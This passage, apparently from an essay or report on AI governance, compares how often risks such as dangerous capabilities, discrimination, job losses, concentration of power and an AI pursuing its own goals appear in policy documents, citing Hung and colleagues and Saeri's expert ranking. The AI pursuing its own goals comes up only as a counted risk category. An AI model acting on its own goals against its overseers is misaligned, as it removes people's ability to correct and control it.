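Dangerous capabilities come up more often than discrimination, but about the same number of documents contain detailed measures against each. The AI safety community's most characteristic fear, that an AI system will pursue its own goals, appears about as rarely as job losses. The low figure for discrimination partly reflects protection under general laws, which Hung and colleagues left out. American civil rights law, for example, already forbids employers to discriminate, with or without software. This explanation is weaker for concentration of power. Saeri's experts ranked it fourth of 24 risks, but only one federal document in six years set out detailed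 measures against it.
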